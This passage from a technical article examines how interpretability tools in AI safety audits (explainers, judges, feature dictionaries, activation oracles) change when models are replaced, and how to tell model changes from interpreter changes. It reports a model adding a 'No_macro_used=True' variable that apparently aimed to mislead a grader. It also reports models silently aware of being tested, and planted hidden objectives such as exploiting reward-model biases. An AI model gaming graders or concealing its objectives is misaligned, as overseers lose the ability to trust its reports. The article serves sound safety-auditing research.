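Anthropic already relies on text descriptions of activations in its safety work. In the audit before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview, the company examined a case where the model used a macro in a task that prohibited them and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Its written output didn't explain why, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead a grader.

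They also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10, the model never expressed it in writing. The team warns that the percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

In several case studies, the team used another method, such as inspecting training data, to confirm what the descriptions suggested. This protects against claims the interpreter invents but not against what it leaves out, because an omission gives an auditor nothing to follow up.

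Reliance on these tools is likely to grow as written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has also reported this trend, finding GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now builds some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

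Anthropic has published little about when it retrains these interpreters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the autoencoders for its most capable models typically start from a Claude checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning or early in reinforcement learning. An autoencoder may therefore come from an earlier checkpoint than the released model. They report that autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they didn't study this carefully. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that to audit a production model, they would initialise the autoencoder from that model. Neither passage gives a test for whether an existing autoencoder is still good enough for a new checkpoint.

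## What happens to findings when the explainer or judge model is replaced

Unlike activation oracles, explainers and judges are usually general-purpose language models, often hosted by a provider that updates and withdraws them on its own schedule. A feature's description, or the score that supports it, can therefore change even if the subject model stays the same.

### Where the result can change

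A developer who wants a scored description of a feature goes through six steps, and a change at any of them can alter the result:

1. Train the feature dictionary. A different random seed produces a partly different set of features.
2. Collect passages in which the feature is active. These depend on the corpus and on which passages the software happens to draw.
3. Ask the explainer for a description. Its version, its prompt and any length limit affect the wording and sometimes the concept.
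4. Build a test. Software selects passages, crops them and, in some tests, marks certain tokens.
5. Ask the judge to apply the description to the test passages. Its version and prompt matter, and so does the code that turns its reply into numbers.
6. Calculate a score and keep the descriptions above a cut-off.

Replacing the explainer usually means rerunning steps 2 to 6. If the labels then change, the new explainer may not be the reason.

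### A new explainer and a new sample

The experiments by van der Ben and colleagues separate several of these changes. They used up to 267 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one thing at a time: the corpus, the draw of ten passages, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini), or the wording of a finished description. The judge was always Gemini Flash. They calculated four scores:

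- Simulation: the judge predicts how active the feature will be, and the score is the correlation with its real activity.
- Detection: the judge picks out the passages in which the feature is active.
- Fuzzing: the judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.
- Purity: the judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score measures whether the feature is most active on the passages that express it.

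Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score after the change. A value near 0, or slightly below it, means that a feature's score before the change does not predict its score afterwards. The researchers call values under 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Each cell below gives the value for Pythia and then for Apertus.

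| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

On every score except fuzzing, replacing the explainer disrupted the results much less than drawing new passages did. Some of the effect of changing the corpus may be real, because a feature can respond to different things in computer code and in an encyclopedia. That would not explain the effect of redrawing passages from the same corpus. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed, so a new explainer with a different writing style could alter fuzzing scores without changing what the descriptions mean.

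Sampling can have a large effect on simulation scores. In all five draws for one Pythia feature, Gemini Flash described the feature in nearly the same words, as algebraic equations and similar mathematical text, but the score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. A developer therefore can't validate a new explainer just by checking that its descriptions resemble the old ones.

Averages can hide these changes. On Pythia, the average detection score was 0.643 with one explainer and 0.637 with the other, but the reported overlap implies that their top tens shared only one feature. Ties probably explain part of this, since a detection score based on 20 yes-or-no answers moves in steps of 0.05 and many features can share a place near the top. Even so, anyone who picks the best-scoring features to monitor or steer with can end up with a very different set after changing the explainer. Averages are not always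 stable either. Across the five draws, Pythia's average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52.

A major upgrade of the explainer would probably have a larger effect than these results suggest. Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini are small models of similar ability, and earlier work reviewed by van der Ben and colleagues found that larger explainers write better descriptions. An upgrade might therefore improve many labels, but a low reliability figure wouldn't distinguish that improvement from noise.

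Two explainers may disagree about a feature because it has no coherent pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three explainers describe 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b and built software that shows a person where the descriptions agree. The person then reads the passages and decides whether the explainers missed a surface pattern, missed the context, or were describing a feature with no coherent pattern. A better explainer could fix the first two problems, but the third requires a better dictionary of features. Kim and colleagues caution that explainers may agree because they share a bias. Their explainers also received different selections of evidence, so a disagreement may come from the evidence rather than the language models.

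### A new seed for the feature dictionary

Retraining a dictionary with a new random seed can remove the feature that a finding is about. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. About 52% of the 16,384 features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature had a 75% chance of reappearing.

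The stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's reconstruction quality. Removing unstable features barely worsened the reconstructions, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. A feature whose label describes a broad concept is thus more likely to have a counterpart in a retrained dictionary than one whose label describes a substring.

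A counterpart may still need a new description, because a cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Unstable features are not necessarily pure noise, either. Taken together, they occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, which suggests that each seed divides that region differently. The same ambiguity lets a rotated dictionary reconstruct activations equally well with different features.

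More training reduced the share of unstable features, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Some other types of dictionary had a smaller share. One had under 1% unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

A description can score highly even if its feature wouldn't reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a new seed. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the features in these dictionaries reappeared across seeds, but some of their descriptions still got high detection scores.

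The seed matters most when an auditor searches for a feature and doesn't find it. If a feature representing a hidden goal appears in half of all dictionaries, a search of one dictionary misses it 50% of the time, and a search of three independently trained dictionaries misses it 12.5% of the time. If it appears in only 5% of dictionaries, a search of three still misses it 86% of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most, with little loss of accuracy. This suits a developer who wants durable labels, but an auditor looking for something rare might prefer to keep the whole pool.

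### A new judge for the same descriptions

Van der Ben and colleagues never changed the judge, so their results don't show what effect replacing it would have. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, comes closer to testing this by giving the same descriptions and passages to different judges and calculating simulation scores. One set covers 400 neurons (single units) of GPT-2 XL, with descriptions written by GPT-4, and the other covers 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small. As a control, Chen shuffled the descriptions of those 49 features so that each judge received the wrong description for each feature.

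| Judge | 400 neurons | 49 SAE features | 49 features, shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.160 | – | – |
| Jev | 0.197 | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.019 |

Jev is a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. It gave the SAE descriptions an average score 70% higher than Llama did, so a cut-off chosen for one judge would be wrong for the other. Shuffled descriptions scored low, which shows that both judges used the text of the descriptions.

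Which judge scores higher can also depend on the metric. Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. But when Chen compared only the order of the predicted activities, GPT-4 was slightly ahead, at 0.083 against 0.074, a gap that could be due to chance. These comparisons are between different kinds of model, not between an old and a new version of one judge, and the averages don't measure how far the judges agree about which descriptions are good.

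Changes to the test can matter as much as changes to the judge. Chen examined fuzzing results stored in the Neuronpedia database for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software had cropped the passages so that the feature peaked on the middle token in 91% of the positive examples. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language model judges averaged 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples, so guessing gives 0.5. A rule that only counted marks did nearly as well as the middle-token rule. The database doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code.

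The existing judges don't seem to have exploited the middle token, although only 16 examples per judge could have revealed it. A future judge might, and its scores would then rise even if it understood the descriptions no better. Newer versions of the scoring software crop and mark passages differently, which removes this shortcut and in some cases creates another. Developers should therefore record the versions of both the judge and the scoring software, and repeat the shuffled-description test after changing either.

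### Three ways a new judge can fail

More detailed evidence on judge upgrades comes from research on scoring text. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge with a simple model:

s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here x is the item, and z(x) lists the judge's assessments of it on criteria such as soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each criterion counts, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that converts the result into a score. An upgrade can change b, w or g, and each change causes a different failure.

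| Failure | What changed | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved origin | b | Scores shift, but the order stays the same | Recalibrate, using items that both versions have scored |
| Changed order | w | Items swap places | Re-score everything, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | g | Most items get the same score | Don't use the new judge for this task |

A judge might rate feature descriptions on accuracy and specificity, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Description A, rated 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for specificity, scores 0.78, while B, rated 0.6 and 0.8, scores 0.64. If an upgrade reverses the weights, A scores 0.42 and B scores 0.76, so their order changes. Recalibration can't fix this in general, because two descriptions with the same old score may need different new ones.

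Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades of open-weight models on 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences. The anchor set had 48 of the proposals, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws. They measured shifts in standard deviations (SD), where a positive shift means the new version is stricter.

| Measure | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
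|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on the anchor set | −0.31 | +0.30 | −0.65 |
| Shift on other proposals | −0.33 | +0.11 | −0.45 |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Top 30% of proposals that changed | 37% | 39% | 59% |

The new Qwen was more lenient by about the same amount on both sets, so Zhang and Yang classify its change mainly as a moved origin. That label slightly understates the change. A pure shift would have kept the proposals in the same order, but the upgrade changed the top 30% by 12 percentage points more than scoring the proposals twice with the same version did. Recalibration corrected Qwen's average but left most of the disagreement about individual proposals.

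The new version of Gemma changed the order. It was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could work for both. It was also much better at separating sound from flawed anchors, so a developer who kept the old version for consistency would have been using the worse judge.

The new version of Mistral distinguished less between proposals, giving 93% of the non-anchor ones the same score. Someone who looked only at the average score would have concluded that it had become more lenient. It still wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, and when asked to list defects without giving a score, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. So it could evidently still assess a proposal, but it no longer turned its assessment into a useful score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and on a set of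 code reviews the same version could still tell good from bad. A developer can't infer from a judge's performance on one prompt or task that it will work on another.

Giving both versions the same extracted facts about each proposal hardly narrowed the gaps. This suggests that the versions differ in more than factual knowledge, but the evidence is limited because the extracted facts covered only about 5% of the problems reviewers had identified.

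Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge on the anchor set with about 200 calls, checking first for lost resolution, then for a changed order, and last for a moved origin. They set the thresholds after seeing most of the data, so these are tentative. They applied the test to two upgrades of hosted models. In one, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but could still separate sound from flawed proposals, so the test indicated recalibration. On a larger set, the two versions gave different pass/fail verdicts on 33% of the proposals, and recalibration reduced this to 19%.

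### Newer judges are not reliably better

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that upgrading a judge model often does not improve it. They compared the judges' verdicts with human preferences and expert labels across four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax. Of 18 tests between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant gain after correction for multiple testing. Both gains came from moving from the smallest Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the next, with 4 billion. In one of these tests, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before, and the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points.

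Two judge models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions can disagree on up to 40% of them if they make their mistakes on different questions. An upgrade that doesn't measurably improve accuracy could therefore change many findings.

Stronger judges were less biased, but the newest MiniMax still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote helped little, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. For the smallest Qwen3, going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

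### From scoring text to scoring internals

The judges in both studies scored text written for people, mostly proposals, answers and code reviews. Neither study tested a judge on model internals, and most of the judges were well behind the best models of late 2026, so the failure rates don't carry over to interpretability. The three failures are still worth checking for, because the reasoning behind them applies to any judge that combines several considerations into one number.

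Failures are easier to notice with some kinds of score than with others. In detection and fuzzing, software compares the judge's answers with the feature's real activity. If a new judge answered yes to everything, every description would get a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and the developer would notice. When a judge rates items directly, such as by grading how suspicious a transcript is, a collapse like Mistral's could give every transcript the same reassuring score.

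A change in how readily the judge answers yes is harder to see in detection and fuzzing scores. Suppose the old judge answers yes for 70% of the passages in which a feature is active and 10% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is (0.70 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.80. If a more lenient judge answers yes for 85% and 25%, its balanced accuracy is (0.85 + 0.75) / 2, which is also 0.80. The miss rate has fallen from 30% to 15% and the false alarm rate has risen from 10% to 25%, but a developer who records only the final score would see no change. Recording both error rates would reveal the difference.

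Interpretability also has an advantage over the scoring of proposals: a feature's real activity is known, so an anchor set of passages needs no human labels. The advantage is weaker for labels that matter for safety. Whether a feature should be called "deception" depends on what the word should cover, which measured activity can't settle.

### Replacing an auditing agent

An auditing agent's findings depend on its language model, tools and instructions. No published study seems to have replaced only the language model and rerun the agent on the same subject model, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

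Findings do seem to depend on the rest of the setup. Agents did better when they had a list of active features (as in AuditBench) or activation differences, and when findings from many runs were pooled.

These dependencies also make it risky to replace the language model and leave everything else unchanged. Developers adjust instructions until the current model does well with them, and the new Mistral's sensitivity to prompt wording suggests that a successor could do badly with the same instructions. A stronger model might also need fewer tools, or use the same tools to look for different things. The surrounding code can distort results too. In a debate experiment by Yang and colleagues, the software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't interpret a judge's opening reply, and it didn't record how often this happened. If an agent's reports go through code like that, its conclusions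 could appear to change after an upgrade that altered only the format of its replies.

Success rates for agents often also depend on a judge, such as the language model that graded the agent's guesses in the study of activation differences. If a developer upgrades both the agent and the judge, a higher success rate might mean only that the new judge is more lenient. Re-grading the old agent's stored guesses with the new judge would separate the effect of the new judge from that of the new agent.

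### Whether a stronger interpreter should reopen old findings

Reopening an audit is most justified when a weak tool found no problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective, and the auditing agents raise no false alarms. If an agent that detects 13% of such objectives finds nothing, the chance falls only to 8.8%. If an agent that detects 90% finds nothing, it falls to about 1%. A developer who had access to the second agent but kept citing the first audit would be relying on almost no evidence when it could get much better evidence. People may also still be using the old checkpoint, so a late discovery would have practical value.

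But the results from Yang and colleagues are a reason not to assume that a newer interpreter is stronger. Detecting more hidden objectives isn't enough if false alarms rise too. Suppose a new agent detects 60% of hidden objectives but also flags 20% of harmless models. A flag from this agent would raise the chance of a hidden objective only from 10% to 25%, which justifies an investigation but doesn't overturn the earlier finding.

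Replacing the interpreter also makes results harder to compare across checkpoints. If the old interpreter examined checkpoint A and the new one examined checkpoint B, a difference between the results could come from the change of checkpoint or the change of interpreter. Running the new interpreter on A as well removes that problem for one pair of checkpoints. For a longer series, the developer would have to re-score every earlier checkpoint each time it upgraded the interpreter, or keep running the old interpreter alongside the new one.

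A developer who can choose among interpreters after seeing their results also has an incentive to cite whichever one found nothing. Choosing the interpreter and its threshold before the audit limits this, as does publishing the results of every version used.

On balance, the claim that a model is safe to use should rest on the best validated interpreter available, even if its results can't be compared with earlier ones. Claims about change, such as that deception has become rarer from one checkpoint to the next, do need comparable results, and a weaker interpreter can support them if it stays the same. A developer can keep an old interpreter to track trends and use a new one for the current safety argument, provided that it doesn't also present the old one's clean result as evidence that the model is safe.

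Keeping the old interpreter is realistic only if the developer controls its weights. Zhang and Yang could fix the exact version of each open-weight judge, but they note that even a dated snapshot of a hosted model doesn't guarantee unchanged weights. With a hosted judge, the developer can at least save the inputs, raw replies and anchor scores while the model is still available, so that a successor model can score the same material.

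## Telling a changed model from a changed interpreter

Suppose an auditor examines checkpoint A with one interpreter and, six months later, checkpoint B with that interpreter's successor. The share of answers flagged as deceptive rises from 2% to 7%. The auditor can't tell from these two numbers whether the model or the interpreter caused the rise.

A change of interpreter could easily account for a rise of this size. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) studied a task on which language model judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. Even on this task, switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 points.

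### Crossing both models with both interpreters

The most direct solution is to run each interpreter on each model. Here is an invented example:

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old interpreter | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| New interpreter | 6% | 7% | +1 point |
| Effect of the new interpreter | +4 points | +5 points | |

On checkpoint A, where the model is the same, the new interpreter flags 4 points more. With the old interpreter, the new model makes no difference. The remaining point is the interaction, which is the amount by which the model's effect depends on the interpreter:

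(7 − 6) − (2 − 2) = 1

Of the 5-point rise, therefore, 4 points come from the interpreter, 0 from the model and 1 from the interaction between them. An auditor with only the first and last results might have attributed all 5 points to the model.

The interaction needs the most care. The new interpreter may detect something in B that the old one can't, which would be very important for safety. It may also raise more false alarms on B. Or the old interpreter may have stopped working on B, as frozen probes often do, in which case it would report 2% no matter how deceptive B had become.

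The result could also be due to chance. With 1,000 independent answers in each cell, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.3 points, so a 1-point result is weak evidence. With 10,000 answers per cell, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points. If both interpreters score the same answers, the noise is usually lower still, and the auditor can read the answers that the interpreters score differently.

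An update can change both what a model writes and the activations it computes for a given text. To separate these effects, the auditor can feed the old model A's stored answers to the updated model B. If the flag rate on those answers stays the same but B's own answers are flagged more often, the difference probably comes from what B writes.

If the old interpreter is no longer available, the auditor can still compare its recorded result on A with the new interpreter's results on both models. This comparison attributes 4 points to the change of interpreter and 1 point, measured with the new interpreter, to the change of model. However, the auditor can't tell whether the old interpreter would have detected the change of model.

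The design is harder to apply to interpreters fitted to one checkpoint. An old probe may need a realignment map to work on B. The map then becomes part of the interpreter and could itself cause a difference.

Even with all four results, the auditor doesn't know which flags are correct. The new interpreter's higher rate on A could mean it catches deception the old one missed, or it could mean it raises more false alarms. To tell which, the auditor needs cases with known answers.

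### How Li separates judge changes from system changes

An anchor set provides such cases. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses one to monitor an AI product whose answers a language model judge scores continuously. The product, which Li calls the system, corresponds to the subject model in an audit. The method has five steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside 200 items that people have scored. Have the judge score them too, and record the average gap between its scores and theirs.
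2. At every fifth item in the live stream, draw one anchor at random and have the current judge score it again.
3. Calculate g = (y − h + 1)/2, where y is the judge's new score and h is the human score, both between 0 and 1. Let q be the average of g from the first step.
4. Update two measures of evidence, which both start at 1. Multiply one by 1 + λ(q − g) to test whether the judge has become harsher, and the other by 1 + λ(g − q) to test whether it has become more lenient. The number λ controls how fast evidence accumulates, and the software sets it from earlier anchors only.
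5. Raise an alarm about the judge if any measure reaches a fixed threshold.

Li's main dataset has five scoring criteria with two measures each, for a total of ten. A threshold of 10/0.1 = 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%.

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so each multiplication leaves the evidence unchanged on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Evidence that starts at 1 then has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, however often someone checks it. If the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.15 lower, g falls by 0.075. With λ = 1, the evidence then grows by 7.5% per anchor and passes 100 after 64 anchors, or 320 live items. Real scores vary, so the actual delay differs.

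A second process accumulates evidence that the quality of the live answers has fallen. Li's rule combines the two alarms, using a waiting period of W items:

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm goes off | No change |
| The anchor alarm goes off before the quality alarm, or up to W items after it | The judge changed |
| The quality alarm goes off, and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W items | The system changed |

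The anchors and their human scores are fixed, so changes to the product can't affect them. But a harsher judge can set off both alarms, which is why the rule requires waiting before attributing the problem to the system.

### Results on two real judge changes

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and on summaries, in simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change at item 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt. In half of the runs with the stricter prompt, the quality of the answers also fell. The table uses W = 300 for the stricter prompt.

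| Judge change | Material | Blamed on the judge | Blamed on the system | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Chatbot answers | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New model | Summaries | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | Chatbot answers | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | Summaries | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are weak evidence for the rule, because the quality alarm responds only to falling scores and a more lenient judge could hardly have set it off. The stricter prompt is the real test, and its results depended on the waiting period. With W = 50, the rule wrongly identified the system as the cause in 29 of the 120 runs on chatbot answers.

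The method also needs enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, it detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs. In a simulated change to a much harsher judge, the same anchors responded so slowly that the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers.

Li compared this method with what the paper calls the industry default, a repeated z-test. Each test checks whether recent anchor scores differ from the baseline at the 5% level. On chatbot answers, the z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, against 3% for Li's method. The 5% error rate applies to a single test, and repetition makes a false alarm more likely, so 27 independent tests would produce at least one 75% of the time. Li's streams allowed up to 240 checks, though the checks overlapped and so weren't independent.

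If the judge and the system both change, Li's rule reports only the change in the judge, on the grounds that a quality alarm from a changed judge is untrustworthy. This matters for safety because a change in the system can go unreported, so an auditor would have to re-examine the system after any judge alarm. Human scores can also go out of date if people's standards change.

For a one-time audit, scoring the whole anchor set once with each interpreter is simpler, because the auditor doesn't need to accumulate evidence over time. Li's method is more useful for continuously monitoring a hosted model, which the provider may change without notice.

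Anchors give only a rough estimate of how much the interpreter's other results have changed. Zhang and Yang measured the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as 0.45 standard deviations on their anchors, but it was 0.73 on a larger set. They suggest a larger check for borderline results, but think about 24 well-chosen anchors can otherwise be enough to classify the change in a judge that still works.

### Stored activations as anchors

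For an interpreter that reads activations, the closest equivalent to Li's fixed items is a set of activations from an old checkpoint. If a new activation oracle gives different answers about the same vectors, the subject model can't be the cause. The auditor also knows the right answer to questions about the text that produced the activations, such as whether it contains a phone number. For questions about the model's state, the auditor may have only the old interpreter's answer, which could have been wrong.

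Stored activations show whether an interpreter has changed, but not whether it can read the new checkpoint. They also can't be used for steering, which requires a running model.

Keeping the old weights is often better than storing activations. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 components per activation, the activations for one 1,000-token transcript take about 0.26 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The weights take 16 gigabytes, about as much as the activations for 61 such transcripts, and can be used to produce activations for any text. Stored activations are more useful to an outside auditor if the developer won't let the auditor keep the weights.

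### Models with a planted objective

Neither kind of record provides a known case of a hidden objective, so researchers have to create one. For example, they taught a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about 52 invented biases in reward models, which grade AI answers. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports that the model exploited even the five biases it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of getting high grades.

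Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the objective, and the fourth, the only team without access to the training data, did not. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder to locate training documents about the biases.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning could find these documents equally well. The researcher's prompt mentioned "potentially concerning behaviors", and the documents discussed similar topics. An interpreter could therefore pass this part of the test without revealing anything hidden. A harder version of the test starts with a recipe where the model has added chocolate for no good reason. Searching for similar text finds only other recipes, while the autoencoder also shows features about reward model biases.

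An auditor can compare two interpreters by running both on the same model with a planted objective and counting how often each finds it. The model doesn't have to be realistic to show that the interpreters differ, but it does need to be suitably difficult, because the test can't distinguish them if both succeed every time.

The choice of planted models can reverse the result. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an auditing agent tools that read or modify a model's internals. The tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents and then learned from example answers not to confess it. When the training also penalised confessions directly, the tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 points. An auditor who tested only one of these groups could conclude that the tools improved the interpreter or made it worse, depending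 on the group.

### Why planted cases may not resemble natural ones

The realism of planted objectives matters when an auditor uses the interpreter's success rate on them to estimate how often it would find natural ones. Planted objectives may be too easy to find, because narrow training can leave the constant trace described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. A natural objective might develop gradually from varied training and leave no such trace.

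Planting an objective can also make it harder to find by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. Compared with the original model, these models scored 85.7% on chat quality and 46.7% on how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then trained new models on the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers, which did less damage. The logit lens, a tool that converts activations directly into likely words, improved more at revealing a model's rule when the model had regained more general ability.

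They found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues, where the logit lens worked better on models with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Something else about the training could explain these correlations, but they suggest that a success rate on planted models could be too low as well as too high, depending on the tool and the training.

Szablewski and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on how a distilled model's teacher was trained. Activation oracles identified the habit in 28.9% of tests when the teacher had learned from example transcripts, but in only 5.6% when it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Reshuffling the training data barely changed the results for the one habit they tested this way. A developer can therefore probably rebuild a planted model from the same recipe and get a similar anchor, but one recipe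 can't represent all the ways a model might acquire an objective.

### What an auditor needs to keep

These comparisons are possible only if someone kept the right material from the earlier audit.

| What to keep | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Weights of each audited checkpoint, including any adapter or quantized version | Running a new interpreter on the old model |
| Activations, with their layer and token position | Testing a new interpreter without the old model's weights |
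| Prompts, answers and labels | Giving both models and both interpreters the same material |
| The complete interpreter | Running the old interpreter on a new model |
| Raw outputs | Applying a new threshold, or comparing interpreters answer by answer |
| Planted models, anchor items and all their scores | Detecting a change after the old interpreter has gone |

Identifying an interpreter requires more than a model name. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge by its checkpoint, chat template, scoring instructions, decoding settings, reply parser and serving software, so changing any of these creates a new judge. A record of a probe or feature dictionary also needs to include the layer, the token positions and any scaling of the activations.

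Raw outputs should include replies that the software couldn't parse. Yang and colleagues treat the record of these failures and how the software handled them as part of a judge's reliability. Zhang and Yang set a good example by releasing all 14,882 of their judge calls, with model identifiers, random seeds and raw outputs.

### What happens when a provider retires the interpreter

An outside auditor who uses a hosted model as the interpreter can't archive its weights. Once the provider retires the model, the old results remain, but nobody outside the company can normally run it on a new checkpoint or ask it why it flagged an old answer.

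Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but this doesn't give outsiders access to them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes an exception for one retired model. OpenAI publishes its own retirement policy. As of early December 2026, the two companies' terms are:

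| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 60 days for public models | Normally 6 months, 3 months for specialised models, and as little as about 2 weeks for previews |
| Recent and upcoming retirements | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026; Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 | GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 |
| Weights after retirement | Kept for at least the company's lifetime | No commitment in the policy |
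| Outside access after retirement | Claude Opus 3, by request through the API | Dedicated capacity in some cases |

Model shutdown dates affect published interpretability research. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used an agent based on GPT-5 and a grader based on GPT-5 mini. OpenAI plans to shut down both on 11 December, along with o3, which described the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. The 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues will last longer because anyone can keep a copy, but their auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. That model is still active, but Anthropic guaranteed it only until 15 October 2026 and could now retire it with 60 days' notice.

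An interpreter can become impossible to reproduce even before its model retires. Anthropic's API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are, so an auditor can't reuse a recorded temperature with that version. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned judge shuts down with its base model, and existing customers can't create new fine-tuned models after 6 January 2027. OpenAI is also due to shut down its stored prompts and evaluation tool on 30 November 2026, so auditors need their own copies of this material.

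The notice period is usually the last chance to run the old interpreter on the current checkpoint and the anchors. If the auditor also runs the new interpreter on them, the difference in results links old measurements to new ones. Each later replacement needs another link, and the errors accumulate. If each link has an independent error of about 1 point, a comparison across four replacements has an error of about 2 points, which would hide the 1-point change in the example above.

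## Which model version published safety findings refer to

An auditor has to know which checkpoint an old measurement came from to link it to a new one. Developers publish many of their safety findings in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a model's release. Many of these findings describe the released model, but findings about a model's internals sometimes describe a different checkpoint.

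### What recent system cards disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights and different safeguards. Its evaluations used the final "snapshot" (Anthropic's word for a checkpoint) unless Anthropic specifies otherwise. The analysis of the model's internals is one of the exceptions.

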